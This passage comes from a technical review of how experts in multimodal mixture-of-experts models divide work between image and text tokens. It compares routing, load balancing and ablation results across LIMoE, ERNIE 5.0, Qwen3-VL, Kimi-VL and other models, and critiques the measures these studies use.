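Neither loss rewards keeping the modalities apart, since text could satisfy both by using nine experts that also process images. The split in LIMoE is therefore emergent. Mustafa and colleagues also tried a loss that does reward separation, based on the mutual information between expert and modality, but accuracy was about 1.5% lower. The text threshold τ does largely determine the number of experts that text uses, which stayed close to e^τ when the researchers varied τ. The image threshold had no such effect, because image tokens already used almost all the experts.

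The model's accuracy depended surprisingly little on the text minimum, staying between 55.0% and 58.3% in every run with a minimum between 6.5 and 32 experts. Lower minimums often made training unstable.

The minimum also affects how pure the text experts can be. Text supplies enough tokens to fill only 2.4 of the 32 experts. If those tokens spread evenly over nine experts, and all 32 experts are equally busy, each of the nine receives 27% text and 73% images. A text token is still about 4.5 times as likely as an image token to go to any given one of the nine. This helps explain why Mustafa and colleagues found mixed experts alongside specialised ones, and why most experts in their smaller eight-expert models handled both modalities.

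Deleting experts gave more direct evidence that they divide by modality. In a model with a text minimum of four, removing 28 of the 32 experts while processing text did not reduce accuracy much, but almost every deletion while processing images did harm to accuracy.

### Eight experts trained on raw patches

The sparse model of Shukor and colleagues is closer to current early-fusion designs, because image patches and words share one sequence and attend to each other. They analysed the experts in a version with 1 billion active parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Each layer has eight experts, with one active per token. The implementation never drops tokens, so LIMoE's main failure can't occur.

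They calculated the specialisation score for captioned images and for web documents that mix pictures with text. On both, the score was high in the early layers, fell towards the middle and rose again in the last layers. The first layer had the most experts that served a single modality. The matching shape of the two curves is reassuring because the datasets contain different proportions of image tokens, which affects the level of the score.

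Shukor and colleagues suggest that middle layers hold more abstract features, which are useful for both modalities. This fits Ogata and Nakashima's finding that image and text directions overlap most in the middle layers of Gemma 4 12B, a dense model.

It is less clear that the split improves the model. After fine-tuning, the mixture-of-experts model averaged 48.2 on visual questions, compared with 47.6 for the dense one, but its score on COCO captions fell from 72.0 to 69.6. The mixture-of-experts model also has more total parameters for the same number of active ones, so the gain on visual questions may not come from the split by modality at all. Shukor and colleagues note that they tried only one configuration of experts.

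### Mostly text experts in a larger model

*Beyond Language Modeling* analyses a model with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Half of the data was text, a quarter was video, and most of the rest was images with captions. A frozen SigLIP 2 encoder converts the images into features. The model learns to predict text and to generate images by diffusion, recovering clean image features from noisy ones.

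Each layer has 256 experts and uses 16 per token. A fixed rule reserves one expert for text tokens and another for image tokens. The router chooses the other 15 from the remaining 254, so routing is almost entirely modality-agnostic, although the two reserved experts may do some of the processing that specialised experts would otherwise do.

The researchers ran held-out text and images through the model and compared how often each expert was active on text and on images. They called an expert a text expert if its rate for text was more than three times its rate for images, a vision expert in the reverse case, and a multimodal expert otherwise. Most were text experts, which dominated the early layers. Later layers contained more vision and multimodal experts.

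The surplus of text experts is surprising, because the model was trained with a load-balancing loss on data that was only about half text. If three quarters of the experts handled only text and the rest only images, each image expert would process about three times as many tokens as each text expert. Even with the looser definition used here, text experts could make up at most two thirds of a layer if text and images supplied equal numbers of tokens and every expert processed the same number. The paper acknowledges that tokens were unevenly distributed over the experts. Its count of text experts therefore overstates the share of computation that goes to text, since a rarely used expert counts as much as a heavily used one.

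The paper's explanation is that language needs more parameters and vision needs more data. In its dense models, the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.47 for language and 0.37 for vision. Its experiments on expert size also support this explanation. When the researchers split the same capacity into smaller experts, image generation stopped improving earlier than language did.

But these results concern performance, and no experiment changed how many parameters a modality needs and then counted its experts. A simpler explanation is that the frozen encoder has already done much of the visual processing before the first expert layer. A version trained on raw pixels might need many more vision experts.

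### Do understanding and generation share experts?

The experts in *Beyond Language Modeling* show little sign of specializing by noise level, although some image generators use separate networks for the noisy and nearly clean stages of diffusion. The researchers sorted the noise levels into ten groups and measured how much each expert's selection rate varied between them. The standard deviation was typically about 15% of the mean, so the rate for an expert chosen for 10% of tokens on average would vary by about 1.5 percentage points.

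They also compared how often the model selected each expert when captioning images and when generating them. The two sets of rates had a correlation of at least 0.90 across the experts in each layer.

That correlation probably exaggerates the agreement, because it includes text experts that neither task uses much. Suppose a third of a layer's experts handle images, their selection rates have a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and the rest are never active for images. The correlation would be 0.88 even if the two tasks' preferences among the image experts were unrelated. A correlation calculated over the image experts alone would be more informative.

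Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) finds much less sharing in a trillion-parameter model trained from scratch on text, images, video and audio. The model's routing is modality-agnostic, and fewer than 3% of its parameters are active for any token. The report takes the most frequently active quarter of the experts for each kind of input and measures the overlap between these sets as intersection over union. Two random quarters would score about 0.14. Image and video understanding shared many experts, as did image and video generation, but the overlap between understanding and generation was relatively low.

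Baidu concludes that experts in ERNIE 5.0 specialise mainly by task. However, the model also receives different inputs for each task, using continuous features from two image networks for understanding and discrete codes for generation. *Beyond Language Modeling* uses SigLIP 2 features for both tasks, and this difference could explain why the two studies disagree. Giving one model the same image in both formats, with the task held constant, would separate the effects of input and task.

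### Why the depth profiles differ

| | Shukor and colleagues | *Beyond Language Modeling* | ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | raw patches | frozen encoder features | encoder features or discrete codes |
| Experts per layer | 8 | 256 | a large pool, under 3% of parameters active |
| What the model predicts | text | text and images | text, images, video and audio |
| Measure | average specialisation score | number of experts past a threshold | overlap of the most active experts |
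| Early layers | strong separation | mostly text experts | low text-image overlap |
| Late layers | separation rises again | more vision and multimodal experts | higher text-image overlap |

All three studies find separation in the early layers. The apparent disagreement is about the late layers, and it may come partly from the measures used. The specialisation score rises when experts strongly prefer either modality, so it could stay the same or even rise in a late layer with fewer text experts but more vision experts. An expert whose selection rate for text is three times its rate for images only just counts as a text expert in *Beyond Language Modeling*, and would have a specialisation score of only 0.19. Calculating that score for the 256-expert model would show how far the two studies really disagree.

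*Beyond Language Modeling* describes its model as separating the modalities in early layers and integrating them in later ones. The growing number of multimodal experts in later layers supports this description, but the growing number of vision experts doesn't, because an expert reserved for images still separates the modalities.

The type of image input probably matters most in the early layers. Raw patches need a lot of visual processing, and Brown and colleagues found that extra capacity for images helped most in the first eight layers of an encoder-free model. Early image experts should therefore be useful in Shukor and colleagues' model, which takes raw patches. SigLIP 2 features need much less processing. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports that a linear classifier recognised objects about as well from the input features as from the output of any transformer layer. The early layers can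 therefore use most of their experts for text.

In the late layers, the training objective is a more likely cause. A model that generates images has to produce an output at every image position, so vision experts remain useful up to the last layer. Shukor and colleagues' model predicts only text. In its last layer, the experts' output at image positions has almost no effect on the text loss, because no later layer uses it, so the experts learn almost nothing from image tokens through that loss. The balancing loss still pushes image tokens towards experts that receive few text tokens, which could separate the modalities without improving the model. This explanation works less well for the layers just before the last, because later attention layers can still use their image vectors, and no one has tested it.

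The number of experts seems a weaker explanation, because it affects how high a score can go but is the same at every depth within a model. In an embedding model with 256 experts per layer, Cui and colleagues also found strong early separation that faded with depth and briefly returned at the end. They adapted an existing model instead of training from scratch, so the comparison is only suggestive.

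None of the studies varied these factors one at a time and measured specialisation at each depth. *Beyond Language Modeling* came close. It compared the performance of mixture-of-experts models trained with two kinds of image features, two ways of predicting images and between 32 and 1,008 experts, but it analysed specialisation in only one of them.

### What could cause the split?

The simplest explanation is that image and text vectors are easy to tell apart. A linear router with matrix P gives similar scores to similar vectors h_1 and h_2, because

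‖Ph_1 − Ph_2‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h_1 − h_2‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* derives a tighter version of this limit and confirms the pattern in five language models. It also finds that the reverse doesn't hold, because tokens with very different vectors sometimes receive similar scores. A large distance between images and text makes a split possible but doesn't guarantee one.

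Since image patches and words enter through different input layers, some division may exist even before training. Measuring the routing of an untrained model would check this with little compute, but none of these studies reports it. A stronger test would change only the router's input, removing the direction that separates image vectors from text vectors, and see whether the experts still split by modality. So far, researchers have tested the link between similar vectors and similar routing only on text.

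Load balancing is the only proposed cause that researchers have changed directly in a model trained from scratch on images and text. The thresholds in LIMoE determined how many experts text used, so balancing affects the size of the split. Balancing doesn't seem to create the split, because specialised experts also appeared under the ordinary losses. ERNIE 5.0 also developed them without an auxiliary balancing loss, although it balances its experts in another way. Cui and colleagues found a split with no such loss during their adaptation, but the model they started from may already have had one.

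Balancing within single documents can penalize a split by modality, and a result in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests how this affects the router. The paper proves, for a simplified loss, that balancing pushes the router to ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common. Its analysis covers only text, but we can extend the argument to two modalities. If we leave out the differences within each modality, we can write an image vector as μ + d and a text vector as μ − d. In a batch that is half images and half text, the common part is μ, so the router can still use d to separate the two. The common part is μ + d in a batch of only images and μ − d in a batch of only text. A router that ignores both must also ignore their difference, 2d, and can then no longer separate the modalities.

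LIMoE provides a partial test. When Mustafa and colleagues routed and balanced tokens in smaller groups, accuracy stayed at 56% with four groups per device but fell to 47% with eight and to almost zero with 128. They suggest small groups give unreliable averages and may contain very similar tokens. They did not report whether the experts also became less specialised.

A third possible explanation is that images and text differ in their token statistics. Words recur constantly in text, some far more often than others, while two raw image patches are almost never identical. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) found that the early layers of language models separate tokens by word frequency and deeper layers by grammatical class. If early layers in multimodal models also sort words by frequency, text would occupy many experts there,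 as it does in *Beyond Language Modeling*. But Ternovtsii and Bilak studied only text, and no one has tested whether word frequency affects how experts divide between text and images.

The amount of each modality in the training data may matter more. LIMoE was trained on many more image tokens than text tokens, and nearly all its experts process images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, text made up at least half of the data, and most experts favour text. Mustafa and colleagues ask whether images and text behave differently in LIMoE because of this imbalance or a deeper difference between the two. They trained models with between 9 and 324 image tokens for every 16 text tokens, which could help answer the question, but they reported only the models' accuracy.

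## Does the split appear when a language model is extended to images?

Many developers add images to a mixture-of-experts language model that has already been trained on text. Zheng and colleagues call this a common design and name DeepSeek-VL2, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V as examples. Load balancing during text training spreads the text tokens across all the experts, so none is left unused for images, and image tokens have to fit into an existing division of work.

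A text-trained router may separate the modalities before it has learned anything about images. In the earlier example, the dog patch was 3u + s. If w_i is expert i's row in the router matrix, the patch's score for that expert is

w_i·(3u + s) = 3 w_i·u + w_i·s

The text vectors in that example have no component along u, so text training never adjusts w_i·u and leaves its value more or less arbitrary. The first term is the same for every image token, and it can easily outweigh the second. A few experts would then receive most patches, regardless of what they show. Recording where image tokens go at the first step of image training would test this argument.

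### Routing before and after multimodal training

*LongCat-Next* compares intermediate layers of a text-only model with those of its multimodal counterpart. The developers first trained the new image and audio components with the language model frozen, then trained everything together, using about 2 trillion tokens in total. Although the routing is modality-agnostic, it came to favor some experts for image tokens and others for audio tokens. It also became more distinct and stable. There is no comparison model with equally long extra training on text alone, so we can't tell how much of that stability comes from the new modalities.

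The mean number of tokens per expert rose 15%, from 507.1 to 584.6, which the paper interprets as fuller use of the model's capacity. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, where T tokens each select k of N experts, this mean is always Tk/N, whichever experts the router chooses. It can change in LongCat-Next because some of the experts do no computation. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) explains that these "zero-computation" experts return their input unchanged, so a token that selects some of them uses fewer real experts. In one of that report's tests, each token selected 12 experts, of which 8 on average were real. With those settings, a 15% rise would mean about 9.2 real experts per token.

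If both versions of LongCat-Next processed the same number of tokens, the rise therefore means more computation per token. It doesn't show that rarely used experts are now used more, because the mean is the same whether the extra tokens are spread over all the experts or go to a few. The training method adjusts the experts' biases to keep the average number of real experts per token at a target, and in LongCat-Flash the average stayed within 1% of that target. If the target didn't change, the average over the whole training mixture could hardly have risen by 15%. Perhaps the tokens in the comparison used more real experts than most, or perhaps the developers changed the target.

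### Do redundant experts absorb the images?

In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*, Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) propose that many experts in a language model duplicate each other, so some can learn to handle images with little loss in text performance. They used LLaMA-MoE, whose developers had randomly divided each feed-forward network of LLaMA-2-7B into 16 experts, with 4 active per token. They trained it to generate images as discrete codes, using 7.5 million captioned pictures.

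They compared two fine-tuning methods. Both train the routers, the experts and small matrices added to the attention weights. In ordinary LoRA, every token uses the added matrices. In partial LoRA, only image tokens do:

image tokens: (W + BA)x

text tokens: Wx

where W is an original weight matrix and B and A are the added ones.

With partial LoRA, image and text tokens mostly used different experts in the early and late layers and shared more experts in the middle layers. In the first layer, experts 1, 2, 4 and 14 received most of the image tokens and were among the least used for text. With ordinary LoRA, image and text tokens often used the same five experts in that layer. Shukor and colleagues also found more separation in the early and late layers than in the middle in their model trained from scratch.

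The average score on nine text benchmarks fell from 60.5 to 45.1 with ordinary LoRA, but only to 60.3 with partial LoRA. Dutt and colleagues suggest that sharing experts overwrote the model's language abilities. That may be part of the cause, but ordinary LoRA also changes the attention computation for every text token, which could cause the loss by itself. Switching off the added matrices for text tokens after training would help separate the two effects. The image error scores on COCO were almost identical (12.58 and 12.57), so the model didn't need separate first-layer experts to generate images equally well.

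The split is also less clearly emergent than it looks. The router can send any token to any expert, but partial LoRA uses a fixed rule that adds a component, BAx, only to image tokens. The first attention layer introduces this difference before tokens reach the first router, and a linear router can easily use it.

To measure redundancy, Dutt and colleagues use co-activation:

ECA(i, j) = N_ij / N_i

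where N_i counts the activations of expert i and N_ij counts how often i and j are active together. They report that the average fell after fine-tuning, especially in the early layers, and conclude that redundant experts had absorbed the new modality.

This evidence is weak. Experts that are often active together may complement each other, which is quite likely in LLaMA-MoE, where they are slices of one network whose outputs were originally added together. The reported fall in average co-activation is also puzzling. Each token uses exactly 4 of the 16 experts, so whenever one expert is active, 3 of the other 15 are too. Counted token by token, an expert's average co-activation is therefore 3/15 = 0.2 however the router behaves. The fall must come from another way of counting, such as averaging over selected pairs or including experts that no token used.

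### Experts in adapter models

In *Aria*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe their model as "multimodal native", meaning that it performs well on several kinds of input, but its architecture is that of an adapter model. They trained its language model on 6.4 trillion text tokens before adding images. Each of the 28 layers has 2 shared experts and 64 routed experts, of which each token uses 6.

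In Aria, each expert's preference for images was measured by dividing its activation rate on visual tokens by its rate on text tokens. A ratio of 9 corresponds to a balanced image share of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the expert's tokens would be visual if the input contained equal numbers of visual and text tokens. Most layers contained experts that strongly favoured visual tokens, and seven layers each had one expert that strongly favoured photographs, video and PDF pages. Aria's balancing loss may have made this easier because it evens out the load between groups of eight experts, so one expert can take many more image tokens than the others in its group.

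*MoMoVL* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found a similar division in MolmoE-1B, a smaller adapter model. An average expert in this model is active for 12.5% of tokens, but 61 of the 1,024 experts were active for more than half of the image tokens. Only 12 of those 61 were active for at least a quarter of the text tokens. About 3.5 experts per layer were generalists, active for more than 20% of the tokens in each modality.

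The October 2026 survey by Marsili and colleagues covers three larger adapter models. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the distribution of experts' text shares has two peaks, with 462 of the 6,144 experts at 0–5% text and 433 at 60–65%. Gemma 4 26B-A4B also has two peaks, while Kimi-VL has nearly a single peak, with most experts close to neutral. Changing the image resolution rarely affected which modality an expert favoured.

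The two groups in Qwen3-VL are far from mirror images. An expert with 5% text has a specialisation score of 0.71, while one with 62.5% text scores only 0.05. Some of the second group's preference for text may simply be a consequence of the first group's existence. Suppose image-only experts take 40% of all image selections, and the remaining experts treat both modalities alike. Those remaining experts receive all the text selections but only 60% of the image selections, so their text share is

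1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%

although none of them has specialised in text.

### Does the number of experts explain Kimi-VL?

Marsili and colleagues suggest that Kimi-VL's experts look neutral because each layer has only 64. But Aria has the same numbers of routed, active and shared experts, and some have strong visual preferences. MolmoE-1B also has 64 experts per layer. Neither study reports a full distribution, so these models could still be less divided than Qwen3-VL.

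A second measurement of the same three models is harder to reconcile with the explanation. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) gave image and text tokens equal weight and counted the experts at the two extremes.

| Model | Experts per layer | Text shares in Marsili and colleagues' survey | At most 5% text (Ge and colleagues) | At least 95% text (Ge and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
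| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 128 | two peaks | 983 of 6,144 (16.0%) | 89 (1.4%) |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | two peaks | 292 of 3,840 (7.6%) | 521 (13.6%) |
| Kimi-VL | 64 | nearly one peak | 208 of 1,664 (12.5%) | 9 (0.5%) |

On these figures, a larger share of experts is strongly visual in Kimi-VL than in Gemma 4, even though Kimi-VL has half as many experts per layer. Kimi-VL's distribution resembles Qwen3-VL's, and Gemma 4 is the exception, with more experts at the text extreme than at the image extreme.

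The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different text. Both use a 5% cut-off for Qwen3-VL, but one finds 462 experts below it and the other finds 983. Ge and colleagues took their text from questions about images, while Marsili and colleagues included law, medicine and school mathematics. An expert that mostly processes legal text could look visual in the first study and mixed in the second. No one has run both sets of text through Kimi-VL to check whether the difference in text explains its single peak.

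### How much of the split comes from load balancing?

Kimi-VL still uses its balancing biases at inference, so Ge and colleagues could switch them off without retraining. They counted an expert as vision-exclusive if its activation rate for image tokens was above average and more than ten times its rate for text tokens. Without the biases, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and the model's behaviour didn't change.

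We would expect this if image tokens naturally concentrate in a few experts and the biases push them towards others that text rarely uses. It also suggests that balancing contributes more to the split than the LIMoE results indicated. Still, 53 vision-exclusive experts remained, so balancing doesn't explain the whole split. The test removed the biases only after training, and a model trained without them might have divided its experts differently.

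Ge and colleagues then removed the vision-exclusive experts, so tokens that would have used them went to their next-best experts instead. Qwen3-VL had 727 of these experts, which received about a quarter of all expert selections for image tokens. Removing them lowered accuracy on eight perception benchmarks and a text-reading test by less than one percentage point on average, no more than removing the same number of random experts did. In Kimi-VL and Gemma 4, removing the vision-exclusive experts also lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones.

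The same study also tried the reverse, continuing to train on text alone. Text tokens moved into the vision-exclusive experts only when load balancing forced them to, which neither improved text performance nor harmed vision. These experts seem to be spare capacity that either modality can occupy. This supports Dutt and colleagues' premise that a language model has room for images, but not their conclusion that learning images uses up the redundancy, since the experts that images occupy in these three models are still replaceable after training.

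### Does the split depend on how images enter?

Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, Aria and MolmoE-1B are adapter models, and their experts still divide by modality to some degree, so the split doesn't require early fusion. Aria shows it doesn't require joint training from the start either. Gemma 4 is evidence only that early fusion isn't required, because Google describes the family as natively multimodal, and it may never have been a finished text-only model.

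An adapter does not prevent the split, even though its projector converts images into the language model's input format. Shukor and Cord found that projected image vectors stay in their own narrow cone at every depth, so a linear router can easily separate them from text.

Whether early fusion strengthens or weakens the split is still unknown, because the models above differ in their experts, balancing methods and training data as well as in how they take in images. A fair comparison would start with one text-trained mixture-of-experts model, extend one copy with an adapter and another with image codes, and train both on the same images with the same balancing method.

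## Do experts follow modality, token type or meaning?

Hundreds of patches in the photograph of the dog show almost identical sand. If one expert processes most of them, it could be an image expert, a beach expert or an expert for tokens that resemble their neighbours. Its image share would be high in all three cases, so we can't infer from a high share what the router responds to.

### Three explanations that can all be partly true

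Experts might specialise by modality, token type or meaning. Token type covers properties that don't depend on context: a word's identity, frequency and part of speech, or an image patch's colour and texture. Meaning covers the subject of a text or picture, the object a patch shows and the sense a word has in its sentence.

A linear router can respond to all of these at once. If a token's vector x is the sum of a modality part m, a type part t and a meaning part s, its score for expert i is

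w_i·x = w_i·m + w_i·t + w_i·s

For the sand patch, the three terms might be 2, 1 and 0.5. We need to know how much each term contributes, and in which layers.

Ordinary prompts can't show whether experts follow modality, token type or meaning, because these vary together. Image tokens usually come before the text, and raw patches, unlike common words, almost never repeat exactly. Neighbouring patches often look alike, which is rare for neighbouring words. An expert that favours early positions, or tokens similar to their neighbours, would therefore look like an image expert.

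Text-only models make the problem easier, since every token has the same modality and any division must follow something else.

### Routing in text-only models

Results from two early models suggested that routing had little to do with subject matter. OpenMoE's developers reported in 2024 that its experts specialised in particular tokens regardless of context. Mistral's Mixtral, from the same year, showed little specialisation by subject, although its routing partly followed token type and syntax. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes the OpenMoE result to insufficient training and suggests that Mixtral's experts divide only weakly by subject because of sparse upcycling, in which all experts start as copies of one dense network. Other studies of text-only models found experts that favour certain parts of speech.

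Newer experiments keep the word fixed and change its context. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* does this with "apple" in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, once in an everyday context and once in computer code. The two uses share most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and found an expert overlap of 14.3% at two routing steps and 33.3% at a third. (Two sets of four experts with one in common have an overlap of 14.3%.)

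Those are single words, but *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports the same effect across a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. Expert overlap is lower when the word has different senses in the two sentences, and the difference is largest in intermediate layers. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are probably also more similar in topic, so the result shows that context affects routing, but not that word sense specifically does.

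Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested token identity against subject matter more directly. They looked inside the experts at individual neurons, the hidden units of each feed-forward network, and scored each neuron by

importance = ‖w‖ √( Σ [g(x) a(x)]² )

where the sum runs over tokens x, g is the router's weight for the expert, a is the neuron's activation and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. In six language models, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for texts in areas such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples from the same area shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples from different areas shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%.

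A repeat of the calculation used only tokens that occurred in every sample, which left between 6 and 11 distinct tokens. In OLMoE, the overlap between different areas doubled from 24% to 48%, so token identity explains a good part of what they share. But across the six models, the gap between same-area and different-area overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size, so the neurons used for the same tokens also depended on the surrounding text.

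Some of that gap may come from format. Zhou and colleagues found that the neuron sets for multiple-choice questions and for other text on the same subject overlapped by 35% on average, compared with more than 60% within each format.

Their results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Most experts contain important neurons for several areas, so they don't look like specialists. But the experts with a disproportionate number of one area's neurons also received more of that area's routing, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

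Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert typically handles a collection of unrelated features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vectors into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any token. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The average would be 1 if each expert covered one coherent subject, and 16.6 if features were assigned at random.

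A value of 1 is a strict standard, because a medical expert could reasonably cover separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. Still, the results are closer to random than to a single subject. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert because they rarely occur together, so they interfere less with each other.

An expert can process equal numbers of image and text tokens even if their content is unrelated, such as patches of fur and the word "therefore". The "multimodal experts" in *Beyond Language Modeling* might combine a few image features with a few unrelated text features.

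Experts in late layers may instead follow the next word. Herbst and colleagues found that late experts in OLMoE perform narrow operations, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX, whatever the text is about. When they measured which words an expert's output promotes, they found much higher specialisation for 5,000 fine categories of words than for 10 broad ones.

### Purity by subject, grammar, colour and position

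Marsili and colleagues measured modality shares in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Kimi-VL, and also examined what else organises the tokens in these models. They used nearest-neighbour purity, which is the share of a token's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the token. This is neighbourhood overlap with labels as the reference. With 12 equally common labels, random neighbours would give a purity of about 8%.

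A study of Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL compared two sets of 12 labels for text tokens, one for the source dataset and one for the part of speech. The tokens grouped better by part of speech than by dataset. For image patches, the study compared dataset, average colour and position in the picture. The patches grouped best by dataset, far ahead of colour and position. These results held across layers in both models.

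This suggests that text follows token type and images follow meaning, but the contrast depends partly on how meaning is labelled. For text, the labels were the 12 datasets, which include three on medicine and at least two on mathematics, so a token from one medical exam next to a token from another counted as a mismatch. When Marsili and colleagues instead used three broad subjects as labels (medicine, mathematics and remote sensing), text tokens grouped only slightly better by part of speech than by subject. Image patches still grouped best by subject.

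Part of speech is also hard to distinguish from word identity. Every "the" is a determiner, so a model that grouped tokens purely by word would also score well on grouping them by part of speech. Excluding neighbours that are the same word could help separate the two.

The main difficulty with images is that datasets differ in style as well as subject. Tissue slides, satellite pictures and geometry diagrams have different textures, contrast and resolution, and average colour captures none of these. The calculation also excludes each patch from its own neighbours, but not other patches from the same picture. If several patches came from one picture, they would automatically share a dataset label, and their similarity would count as evidence of organisation by subject.

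Purity also describes the vectors that the router receives, so it doesn't show which experts the router selects. A router could give no weight to the directions that separate medical images from maps and send both to the same experts. Tight clusters make a division by subject likely, because similar vectors get similar router scores, but confirming it requires measuring which experts are selected.

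### Related objects share experts

A second experiment by Marsili and colleagues does measure routing, and it uses a single dataset, which removes most differences in style. They took 100 small photographs for each of 200 object classes and recorded which experts processed the patches. An expert belonged to a class if it was active on at least m patches in 60% or more of that class's images, with m between 3 and 16. For classes a and b, they then computed

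Z(a,b) = (J(a,b) − μ) / σ

where J is the number of experts that the two classes share divided by the number that either uses, μ is the average overlap of a and b with all other classes, and σ is the standard deviation of J over all pairs.

Across the 19,900 pairs of classes in Qwen3-VL, this score had a correlation of −0.380 with semantic distance, which measures how far apart two classes are in the WordNet dictionary's tree of concepts. The correlation was −0.343 in Gemma 4 and −0.349 in Kimi-VL. So related objects tend to share experts in all three models, although semantic distance accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the score in Qwen3-VL.

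Related objects also tend to look alike, which makes it hard to tell whether experts follow meaning or appearance. Marsili and colleagues answer that some pairs with high expert overlap look different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers. But cats and retrievers both have fur, and people often photograph both at home, while jellyfish and sea slugs both appear under water. Such visual similarities could easily mislead, as the apparent deer expert of Tangtartharakul and Storrs did. A stronger analysis would measure visual similarity with an image encoder trained without text, subtract the expert overlap that this similarity predicts, and then check whether semantic distance predicts what remains.

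### Reading an expert's topic from the router

Marsili and colleagues also developed a method, ExpertLens, for guessing an expert's subject without running any data through the model. An expert's row w_i in the router matrix points towards the kind of token that the expert receives, so ExpertLens applies the logit lens to that row, multiplying it by the model's output matrix U:

z_i = U w_i

An expert's decoded vocabulary is the ten words with the highest scores in z_i. Qwen3-VL itself then classifies each word as related or unrelated to a given subject, and the expert counts as a specialist in that subject if at least nine of the ten words are related to it.

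The method found 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 remote-sensing experts in layer 18 of Qwen3-VL. Text tokens and image patches from datasets on each subject mostly activated the matching group, although the match was weaker for mathematical text. Some of the same experts respond to both medical words and medical images, which is among the better evidence for routing by meaning across modalities.

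The labels are noisy, though. The judge sometimes classified the fragments "ly" and "ness" as medical, and "wards" or a line break as remote sensing. The method labels 2,768 of the model's 6,144 experts (45%) as mathematical. Digits and brackets count as mathematical words, so many of these experts may only handle numbers and punctuation, which would make them specialists in a token type.

### What the fine-tuning test shows

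If the labels identify experts that matter for a subject, training only those experts should improve the model on it. Marsili and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then medicine, then remote sensing, with 4,000 examples for each. They updated the selected experts, the router, the attention projections and the output matrix, which together made up 21.7% to 47.0% of all parameters. The table gives accuracy on each subject at the end of its training stage.

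| Parameters trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 63.8 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| ExpertLens experts and shared parameters | 64.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| Equally many random experts and shared parameters | 60.8 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| LoRA | 55.8 | 52.0 | 49.4 |

Training the selected experts matched full fine-tuning and was four times as fast on average. It also beat training random experts, which suggests that the choice of experts matters.

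In another control, however, the random experts came only from those that ExpertLens had not selected, and the model did just as well on mathematics, though worse on the other two subjects. A fully random set should contain about 45% mathematical experts, yet it scored lower than both the set with only mathematical experts and the set with none. If the labels reflected mathematical function, the mixed set should have scored in between. Chance differences between training runs may explain this result, but either way the test doesn't show that the experts labelled mathematical have a mathematical function.

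The evidence is better for medicine and remote sensing, but it still has a simpler explanation. An expert that receives many medical tokens also gets more training signal from medical examples, whatever it computes. Selecting experts only by how often the current subject activated them gave an average score of 56.0, nearly as high as the 56.5 for ExpertLens. Much of the improvement also depended on the shared parameters. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts gave 52.2 on mathematics. Also training the router raised this to 63.4, and adding the other shared parameters raised it to 66.1.

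The test shows that ExpertLens finds useful places to train. To show that the medical experts hold medical abilities, researchers would have to remove them and see whether this does more damage than removing other experts that are equally active on medical inputs.

### Reading an image and writing an answer

Routing also changes between reading a prompt and writing the reply. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Routing Aggregation*, divided each example into three phases: the image tokens, the question tokens and the tokens of the generated answer. For each phase, they measured how widely routing spreads over the experts:

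breadth = exp(H(p)) / N

where p is the distribution of expert selections, H its entropy in natural logarithms and N the number of experts. If a phase divides its selections evenly among 16 of 64 experts, its breadth is 0.25. In four vision-language models, writing the answer had a lower breadth than reading the image.

This comparison changes modality and phase together, because the image phase contains only image tokens and the answer contains only text. The question is the natural control because it is text that the model reads rather than generates. If the question and answer are routed similarly, modality is the more likely cause, whereas a large difference would suggest phase. Short answers to benchmark questions also use a limited vocabulary, which could narrow the routing by itself.

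Zhang and colleagues used the phases to decide which experts to merge when shrinking a model. With 62.5% of the experts left in DeepSeek-VL2-Small, their method averaged 57.1 on three multimodal benchmarks. The average fell to 53.5 when they ignored the phases, and to 51.7 when they assigned each expert another expert's phase profile. So the profiles contain information that helps preserve the model's performance. Some of that information may simply be the division between images and text, which could be tested by merging experts using only those two labels. The researchers warn against treating the profiles as universal semantic labels for experts.

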